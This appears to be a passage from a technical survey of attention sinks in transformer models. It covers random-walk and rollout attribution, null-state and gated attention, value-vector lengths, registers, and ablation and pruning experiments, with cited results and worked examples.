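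*Tracing the Evidence* (Yuan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses no exit. Its method, VTRACE, finds the image patches and words behind a vision-language model's response. The matrix W scores direct contributions between tokens and has zeros on the diagonal, so every path has fewer steps than there are tokens and the sum over path lengths has finitely many terms. VTRACE scales W by its largest entry, discounts each step by γ and computes (I − γW)^(−1) − I. In one example, where a model's response depended on an officer's cap, the relevant patch ranked 164th of 176 by direct attribution, 51st by the single strongest path and 2nd when all paths were counted.

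On MMStar, a visual reasoning benchmark, Yuan and colleagues removed tokens in order of score and measured how much of the response's likelihood remained. The area under the resulting curve, where lower is better, was .180 for VTRACE, .204 for the next best method and .273 for attention rollout. VTRACE also changes the weights and rebalances the scores of images and text, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the gain comes from adding up paths. The entries of W are not probabilities, and a token's total can grow simply because it has more paths to the response.

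FlowTracer (Dong, Li and colleagues, *How Does Reasoning Flow?*, 2026) runs forward from the question and makes the answer the exit. For each token i, it first computes h(i), the summed weight of all paths from i to the answer. It then multiplies the attention weight between i and each later token k by h(k)/h(i), so that the weights out of each token sum to one and all the flow reaches the answer. A token's score depends on how much of the flow passes through it.

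To test the scores, Dong and colleagues blocked attention to 20% of the tokens in a model's solutions to school mathematics problems, then let the model continue.

| Blocked tokens | Answer changed | Correctness reversed |
|---|---|---|
| Highest flow | 45.9% | 14.9% |
| Random | 29.5% | 4.5% |
| Lowest flow | 14.9% | .5% |

The differences are large, but position could explain part of them. If every token attends evenly to the earlier ones and the answer is the last token, the flow through the generated token at position k is 1/k. This equals the visit probability in an even head, so high-flow tokens will tend to come early in the solution. A control group of tokens at the same positions would show how much flow matters beyond position. Many high-flow tokens were also punctuation marks and line breaks, where sinks are common, so blocking them may have disrupted the heads that use them to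 hold unused attention.

In *Maintaining Informative Coherence*, Wu and colleagues compute the visit probabilities from the fundamental matrix, dividing by the diagonal as above. They treat hard-to-reach tokens as more informative. On 500 news questions, masking the tokens with the highest information scores reduced a Llama-2 model's accuracy more than masking random tokens.

The method built on these scores had mixed results. With LLaMA3-8B, it raised one multiple-choice measure on TruthfulQA from 57.3 to 60.3 and lowered another from 39.9 to 39.4. On a set of factual questions from Wikipedia, the method scored 50.7, compared with 55.7 for DoLa, an existing decoding method.

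### Attention with a null state

Some models build an exit into attention itself. According to Sok and colleagues, Miller proposed in 2023 to add a constant to the softmax denominator, so that a head can give every token a weight close to zero. With a constant c, the weights become

A_ij = exp(s_ij) / (c + exp(s_i1) + … + exp(s_ii))

The rest of the row, c divided by the same denominator, belongs to a null state that is not a token. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) describes a learned version, in which each attention head has its own bias in the denominator and can therefore attend to no token. *Heads of Security* (2026) explains that the model adds one learned score to each row before the softmax, then discards that score's probability without renormalising the other weights. Gu and colleagues tested an extra key whose value vector is fixed at zero, which gives the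 same chain.

The null state has no query, so it has no row in the transition matrix. Adding a row that gives it a weight of 1 on itself completes the matrix and makes the null state absorbing. The first token is now transient, because it also gives the null state some weight. Half of the layers in OpenAI's two models let each token attend only within a 128-token window, but every query in those layers can still attend to the null state.

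The made-up weights below correspond to a constant of 5. The weights among positions 2 to 4 are the same as in the original example, but most of the weight that went to the BOS token now goes to the null state.

| Query position | Null state | Key 1 (BOS) | Key 2 | Key 3 | Key 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (BOS) | .8 | .2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | .5 | .3 | .2 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | .5 | .2 | .2 | .1 | 0 |
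| 4 | .5 | .1 | .1 | .2 | .1 |

From position 4, the expected visits to positions 2, 3 and 4 are still .20, .25 and 1.11. The BOS token now has a comparable score, (.3 × .20 + .2 × .25 + .1 × 1.11)/.8 = .28. If the BOS token were still a sink, it would get more visits. *Attention Sinks and Compression Valleys in LLMs* (2025) finds such BOS sinks in gpt-oss-20b.

With the null state, the chain is no longer guaranteed to be absorbed at position 1, but visits are still skewed toward early tokens because of the mask. Suppose every token gives half its attention to the null state and spreads the rest evenly over the tokens it can see. If the chain starts at a token chosen uniformly at random, visits are proportional to the PageRank scores, with α = .5, of a head that spreads all its attention evenly. The first of 1,000 tokens then gets 2.8% of all visits, 28 times an equal share. If every token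 gives the null state only .01 of its attention, the first token gets 93%.

Adding the same number to every token's score in a row doesn't change the weights in an ordinary softmax. *Heads of Security* points out that it does change them when there is a null state whose score stays fixed. In row 3 above, doubling the exponentials of all three token scores would reduce the null state's weight from .5 to .33. The row therefore shows how strongly the query attends to tokens overall, as well as how it divides its attention among them.

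An analyst can lose this information by accident. Rescaling the token weights to sum to one gives position 1 a weight of 1 on itself, which makes the first token absorbing again. The same happens in a rollout if the analyst adds the null state's share back to the residual path because a head that attends to nothing leaves the token's vector unchanged. Keeping the null state as an exit avoids this but undercounts the residual path, since the vector passes through the layer intact.

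#### Output gating leaves the chain unchanged

Gated attention has no null state. *Attention Sinks as Spectral Spikes* (Kim, Shin and Park, 2026) studies a gate that multiplies a head's output after the softmax, so the attention weights in each row still sum to one and the first position is still absorbing.

The gate changes how quickly the walk reaches position 1. Kim and colleagues cite a result in which this kind of gate reduced the attention on the first token from 46.7% to 4.8%. If every later token gave the first token exactly those shares, the walk would take an average of about two steps without the gate and 21 with it.

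One could include the gate in the chain by multiplying each row of A by its gate value and sending the remainder to a null state. With a gate value of 0.3, position 1 would keep a weight of 0.3 on itself and exit with probability 0.7. This works if a head has one gate value per query. In the most effective version, however, each number in the head's output has its own gate value. The gate can then block one part of a token's value vector and pass another, which a single exit probability cannot represent.

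## Whether the mass on the sink carries content

Deleting the sink's column, resetting it or treating the sink as an exit all rest on the assumption that attention to the sink is unimportant. The attention matrix isn't enough to confirm this because it leaves out the value vectors, which determine what a token adds when another token attends to it.

### Short value vectors and large weights

When position i attends to token j, the token adds a vector of length A_ij‖v_j‖ to the head's output, where ‖v_j‖ is the norm of its value vector. *Attention is Not Only a Weight* (Kobayashi et al., 2020) proposes using this length instead of the weight alone. The paper measures it after applying the output matrix, so it describes what the token adds to the residual stream.

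The BOS token usually has a short value vector. *Active-Dormant Attention Heads* (2024) found that in one first-layer head of Llama-3.1-8B, this vector was much shorter than those of meaningful words and shorter even than those of delimiters. *Geometric Analysis of Token Selection in Multi-Head Attention* (2026) measured the length of the first token's value vector relative to a typical one from the same head in five models, and found a median ratio between .05 and .30.

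A head that attends mostly to short value vectors has a small output, since the output can't be longer than the sum of A_ij‖v_j‖ over j. *One Token Is Enough* (2026) uses this bound to argue that such a head leaves the residual stream almost unchanged. But the sink can supply most of that small output. In the table, all value vectors except the sink's have a length of 1.

| Weight on the sink | Length of the sink's value vector | Length the sink adds | Most that all other tokens can add |
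|---|---|---|---|
| .8 | .05 | .04 | .20 |
| .8 | .30 | .24 | .20 |
| .98 | .10 | .098 | .02 |

The other tokens often add less than this maximum because their value vectors point in different directions. If 100 tokens share a weight of .2 equally and their value vectors are all at right angles, they add only .02 in total. So when the sink's value vector is short, the head does little by attending to the sink, but the sink's part of the output may still be significant compared with the rest.

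### A chain weighted by value length

One can include value lengths in the walk by multiplying each attention weight by the length of the key token's value vector and rescaling the row. The probability of moving from i to j is then

A_ij‖v_j‖ / (A_i1‖v_1‖ + … + A_ii‖v_i‖)

Suppose the BOS token in the four-token example has a value vector of length .1 and the others have length 1. The transition probabilities become:

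| Query position | Key 1 (BOS) | Key 2 | Key 3 | Key 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (BOS) | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | .29 | .71 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | .19 | .54 | .27 | 0 |
| 4 | .13 | .22 | .43 | .22 |

Row 1 is unchanged, so position 1 is still absorbing and TokenRank is still (1, 0, 0, 0). But from position 4, the walk now takes 4.45 steps on average to reach the BOS token, up from 1.56. With restarts and α = .85, the BOS token's PageRank score falls from 85% to 68%, and position 2's rises from 6% to 20%.

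Position 2 gains so much because its weight on itself rises from .2 to .71. As the BOS token's value vector shrinks toward zero, this weight approaches 1, and rows 2 to 4 approach those we get by deleting the BOS column and renormalising. Deleting the column and renormalising is therefore equivalent to assuming that the sink's value vector is zero and all the others have the same length.

Rescaling also hides how much the head writes at each position. Before rescaling, rows 2 to 4 sum to .28, .37 and .46. If no value vector is longer than 1, an analyst can keep these sums and send the missing probability to a separate exit state. Position 1, the BOS token, then keeps a weight of only .1 on itself and is no longer absorbing. Starting from position 4, the expected visits to positions 2, 3 and 4 are .20, .25 and 1.11, the same as when the BOS token was the exit, and the BOS token gets .11. Kim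 and Park's PRKV applies value lengths only after the scores are computed, so the walk doesn't change.

A score based on lengths leaves out direction, however. The contributions of two tokens with equal weights and opposite value vectors cancel, but each token gets half of the score. ALTI, which Ferrando, Gállego and Costa-jussà introduced in 2022, accounts for direction. It splits the output of the attention block, including the output matrix, the residual path and normalisation, into one vector per input token. A token scores higher the closer its vector is to the total.

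For example, suppose three tokens contribute (3, 0), (−1, 0) and (0, 1), which sum to (2, 1). ALTI measures lengths by adding absolute values, so the total has length 3. The three contributions are at distances 2, 4 and 2 from it. Subtracting each distance from 3 and replacing negative results with zero gives 1, 0 and 1, or shares of .5, 0 and .5. Lengths alone would give shares of .6, .2 and .2, even though the second token's contribution cancels part of the first's.

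ALTI then multiplies the layers' matrices, as rollout does. In a causal model, the first row is again (1, 0, …, 0). This is true of any nonnegative score that respects the mask and whose rows each sum to one.

### When every query attends to the same sink

Fesser and colleagues prove that a strong sink makes a head output almost the same vector at every position. Suppose every query gives the sink s a weight of at least 1 − ε. The output at position i is A_is v_s plus the contributions of the other tokens, whose weights sum to at most ε. The combined length of those contributions is therefore at most ε times the length of the longest value vector. Apart from this error, the output at every position is a multiple of v_s, so the output matrix is approximately rank one.

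With ε = .1 and value vectors of length 1, the shared part has a length of .9 to 1 and the rest at most .1. But if the sink's value vector has length .1, the shared part shrinks to between .09 and .1, and the rest can be just as large. The rank-one description is therefore useful only when the sink's value vector isn't too short.

A second lemma shows that if a head attends strongly to one token and still has a negligible output, that token must have a short value vector. If no output is longer than δ and the longest value vector has length V, the sink's value vector has length at most (δ + εV)/(1 − ε). With δ = .05, ε = .1 and V = 1, that bound is .17.

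Removing the sink's term from the output subtracts a shift along v_s that is nearly the same at every position, and keeps everything the other tokens contribute. If the shift were exactly the same everywhere, removing it would not change the differences between positions. An analyst who removes it can lose the variation in A_is, which shows how strongly each query attends to the sink.

A BOS token at position 1 is the same in every text and receives no information from other tokens, so its value vector in a given head never changes. The token contributes this fixed vector multiplied by an attention weight that depends on the query, so only the weight can carry information about the text. A sink later in the text can also carry information in its value vector, which can draw on all the tokens before it.

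A fixed vector can still be useful. *On the Nature of Attention Sink that Shapes Decoding Strategy in Omni-LLMs* (2026), which studies models that take several kinds of input, argues that the sink acts as a bias shared by all tokens, even though its value vector is short. Rotating each head's output toward the sink's value vector, without changing the output's length, improved performance. Later layers can evidently use this direction, but because the experiment strengthened the sink's contribution, it doesn't measure how large that contribution was originally.

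Kim and colleagues reach a related result from the covariance between positions in a head's output. Each column of the attention matrix adds a rank-one term, which is large for a sink. They assume that all value vectors have the same typical length, but a value vector a tenth as long would make its term a hundred times smaller. In a gated Qwen model, the main pattern of variation before the gate often matched the columns that received the most attention. They counted as sinks up to eight positions per layer whose column sums were at least half the largest, so this result isn't specific to the BOS token.

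### Sinks that carry something

In the vision transformer DINOv2-G, Fesser and colleagues found two groups of sinks. The first group, mostly in early and middle layers, had value vectors less than a fifth of the normal length. The second, mostly in deeper layers, had value vectors of normal length and nearly rank-one outputs. Setting the second group's value vectors to zero substantially changed the model's final patch vectors, but replacing them with sink values from another image had much less effect, so most of what these sinks contribute seems to be the same for every image.

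A sink can also carry specific content when a task requires it. Fesser and colleagues trained a two-layer model to pick one token from a sequence and add a transformed copy of it to every position. That token became a sink with a value vector of normal length. When they replaced its second-layer value vector with one from another sequence, the outputs switched to the other sequence's content, and the error relative to that content fell from 1.91 to 0.23. Su and colleagues' definition would exclude this token because it carries information, but its attention column looks like any other sink's.

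#### Registers in vision models

Darcet and colleagues (2024) proposed giving vision transformers extra tokens, called registers, that hold no part of the image. According to Fesser and colleagues, this work treats some sinks as a workspace where the model collects global information about an image and passes it back to the patches.

In a version of DINOv2-G with four registers, the registers received most of the attention that had gone to other sinks. Most of these register sinks had short value vectors, and a smaller group had value vectors of normal length and nearly rank-one outputs. Heavy attention to a register therefore does not by itself show that the register stores anything about the image.

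Registers did help in models that Fesser and colleagues trained themselves. On the VOC12 segmentation test, the average overlap between predicted and correct regions rose from .438 to .499, while image classification accuracy stayed at about 69%. These scores don't show whether the registers helped by storing information or by absorbing unused attention.

#### Catch, tag and release

*Attention Sinks and Outlier Features* (Zhang, Khan and Papyan, 2025) proposes that some sinks mark groups of tokens for later layers. Tokens after the sink attend to it, and the head then adds the sink's value vector to each of them as a tag. Later layers use the tag to identify which tokens belong together.

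A two-layer model that averages the numbers after a separator shows how attention to a sink can carry information. Each number x starts as the vector (x, −1), and the separator starts as (0, −s) with a large s. Scores are dot products, so a number x after the separator has a score of s with the separator and xy + 1 with another number y. For a large enough s, nearly all of x's attention goes to the separator. The value matrix erases the first coordinate and reverses the sign of the second, so every number after the separator receives approximately (0, s). The second layer attends only to numbers tagged with this large value and averages them.

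Here the sink's value vector is very long, and deleting its column would remove the only sign of where the average should begin. The theorem gives one set of parameters that performs the task. It doesn't show that every solution needs a sink, although the abstract claims that averaging requires the mechanism.

The evidence from a trained model is more limited. In one head in layer 3 of Phi-3 Medium, tokens attended to two different sinks, and the head's outputs formed groups according to which sink each token attended to. The same groups appeared in the residual stream at layer 17. This shows that the tags can survive through many layers, but not that the model uses them.

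Zhang and colleagues looked for such a use by comparing three ways of removing half of Phi-3 Medium's weights. OATS, which preserves the low-rank structure they connect with sinks, did about as well as Wanda and SparseGPT on exam questions when the prompt contained no examples. Its lead grew with more examples in the prompt, which fits the idea that tags help separate the examples. But the three methods also change the model in other ways, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of the sinks.

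Zhang and colleagues limit their account to sinks that appear later in a text and depend on its content. They expect previous explanations, such as unused attention, to hold for the first token. An analyst therefore has more reason to delete the BOS column than to delete every column with a large sum, because the later columns may show how the model divides the text.

*Attention Sinks as Internal Signals for Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models* also suggests that sinks differ in this way. It found that its detector relied mainly on sinks with relatively long value vectors.

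### Removing the sink from a running model

Removing the sink while the model runs tests something different from correcting a saved attention matrix, and the results of removal depend on exactly what is removed.

Fesser and colleagues compared several changes in a small one-head model. The head had to leave some tokens unchanged and cancel others, and a spare token could serve as a sink. The tokens that had to stay unchanged placed 99.3% of their attention on the sink, while the tokens to be cancelled placed 1.2% there. After multiplication by the output matrix, the sink's value vector was about 1/125 as long as an ordinary token's.

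| Change to the running model | Mean squared error |
|---|---|
| None | .019 |
| Set the sink's value vector to zero | .019 |
| Delete the sink column and renormalise | .144 |
| Give the sink an ordinary value vector | .500 |

Setting the sink's value vector to zero removes the sink's contribution without changing the other weights. This is equivalent to deleting the sink's column without renormalising, and here it did no harm. Renormalising made the head add a mixture of tokens to which it had given almost no weight. So for this head, the rows that don't sum to one describe its output better than the renormalised rows do.

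The sinks with short value vectors in pretrained vision transformers behaved similarly. Setting their value vectors to zero made little difference, but removing attention to them was much more disruptive.

*Attention Sink Forges Native MoE in Attention Layers* (2026) set the first token's value vector to zero in two language models, either in all heads or only in those that gave the token more than 0.75 of their attention. It concludes that the value vector carries no useful semantic information in these strong-sink heads. This directly supports ignoring the sink's contribution in such heads, but not in heads with weaker sinks.

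#### Removing the BOS token

Removing the BOS token from the input is a much larger change. *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?* tested this on models with about 120 million parameters. Some were trained with a BOS token always at the start of the input, and others with boundary markers only between documents. In half of the cases below, tokens could attend only to their own document and any fixed BOS token.

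| Training | Test input | Heads with a first-token sink | Validation loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Markers between documents | With marker | 65.10% | 2.69 |
| Markers between documents | Without marker | 65.15% | 2.70 |
| BOS always first | With BOS | 90.84% | 2.69 |
| BOS always first | Without BOS | .05% | 7.56 |
| Markers, attention within documents | With BOS | 83.33% | 2.67 |
| Markers, attention within documents | Without BOS | 50.24% | 2.68 |
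| BOS always first, attention within documents | With BOS | 90.56% | 2.67 |
| BOS always first, attention within documents | Without BOS | .00% | 7.78 |

A rise in loss from 2.69 to 7.56 means the typical probability of the correct next token falls from about 7% to 0.05%. But this happens only in models trained with a BOS token always in the first position. The other models keep a sink on whatever token comes first, and their loss barely rises.

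The paper argues that sinks prevent over-mixing, in which repeated averaging makes the tokens' vectors too similar. In Gemma 7B, changing "greatest" to "best" in a prompt changed the other tokens' vectors more when the BOS token was missing. One Gemma head attends to the previous token if it is an apostrophe and otherwise to BOS. In that head, BOS has the shortest value vector and the apostrophe has the longest. Larger models, which have more opportunity to over-mix, also have more sinks. In Llama 3.1, the proportion of heads with an average BOS weight above 0.8 rises from 46% at 8 billion parameters to 78% at 405 billion.

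On this explanation, the BOS token is important to the model because attending to it adds so little. So the damage from removing the token doesn't rule out omitting its contribution from an importance score.

#### Removing whole heads

Sok and colleagues pruned the heads with the most attention to the BOS token but kept the token itself. They set each chosen head's part of the output matrix to zero, without further training, and left the first and last layers intact. They compared this with Wanda-SP, a pruning method based on weights and activations, at the same pruning ratio.

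| Model | Pruning ratio | Average accuracy, before and after | Accuracy with Wanda-SP | Perplexity, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-4B | 12.5% | .648, .641 | .594 | 10.2, 11.3 |
| Qwen3-4B | 12.5% | .649, .643 | .618 | 17.3, 19.9 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 25% | .716, .694 | .573 | 10.2, 13.6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 25% | .673, .631 | .572 | 7.7, 20.6 |

The small losses at 12.5% suggest that many sink heads contribute little to these tasks. Losses on some tasks were larger than the average, though, with Llama's accuracy on MMLU falling from .653 to .524. Wanda-SP had lower average accuracy but kept Llama's perplexity much lower, at 10.8.

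Pruning a head removes both the sink's contribution and everything the head takes from other tokens. If test performance drops only slightly, neither part was essential to the tests. A large drop doesn't show that the sink carried content, because the cause could be the loss of the small share of attention that went to other tokens.

### Routing and influence

Even with value vectors included, the walk describes how information can move between tokens, not how much a token affects the model's prediction. *Layer-wise Positional Bias in Short-Context Language Modeling* (Rahimi, Nouri and Yaghoobzadeh, 2026) makes this objection to studies of position bias that use attention rollout.

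A theorem in *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?* gives an upper bound on how sensitive a token's final vector can be to another token's input vector. The bound is a constant times the sum, over all paths between the two tokens, of the product of the attention weights along each path, with an allowance for the residual path. Because the theorem connects rollout score to influence only through an upper bound, a token can have a large rollout score and no influence, for example if the value matrices erase its vector.

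The bound also treats the attention weights as fixed, so it leaves out a second kind of influence. A token's key affects how much attention other tokens get. If o_i is the head's output at position i, a small increase in the sink's score s_is changes that output at the rate

A_is (v_s − o_i)

Suppose the sink has a zero value vector and a weight of .9. The derivative of the output o_i with respect to the sink's score is then −.9 o_i, so raising the score by .1 shrinks the output by about 9%. The sink adds nothing to the output directly, but it affects how much the other tokens contribute. A value-weighted chain leaves out this effect, while a gradient taken through the softmax includes it.

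Rahimi and colleagues used a gradient method called layer conductance. It gradually changes the input from zero vectors to the real text and measures how much of the resulting change in the predicted token's score passes through each position in a given layer. They tested GPT-2, GPT-Neo-2.7B, Phi-2 and Llama-3-8B by moving a ten-word window through eight texts, so that every word they scored appeared once at each position in the window.

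In early layers, the last two positions had about 30% to 40% of the importance, where an even split would have given them 20%. The first two had more than 25% in Llama-3 and GPT-Neo, and less in Phi-2. Importance shifted steadily toward the end with depth, until the last word had nearly all of it. Scrambled text produced almost the same profiles, with correlations above .99.

These results show much less influence at the start than a collapsed rollout suggests, but the shift with depth is partly built into the measure. A language model predicts the next token from the last position's final vector, so after the final layer all the credit must go to the last position. In later layers, conductance credits the position that holds the information by then, which may not be where the information entered the model. Only the early-layer profiles come close to measuring the influence of the input tokens,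 which is what rollout is meant to estimate.

Ablation tests can separate a sink's direct contribution from the effect of the attention it diverts from other tokens. Setting its value vector to zero removes only the direct contribution, while masking the sink also redistributes its attention to other tokens. In Fesser and colleagues' one-head model, only masking raised the error, so nearly all of the sink's influence came from diverting attention.
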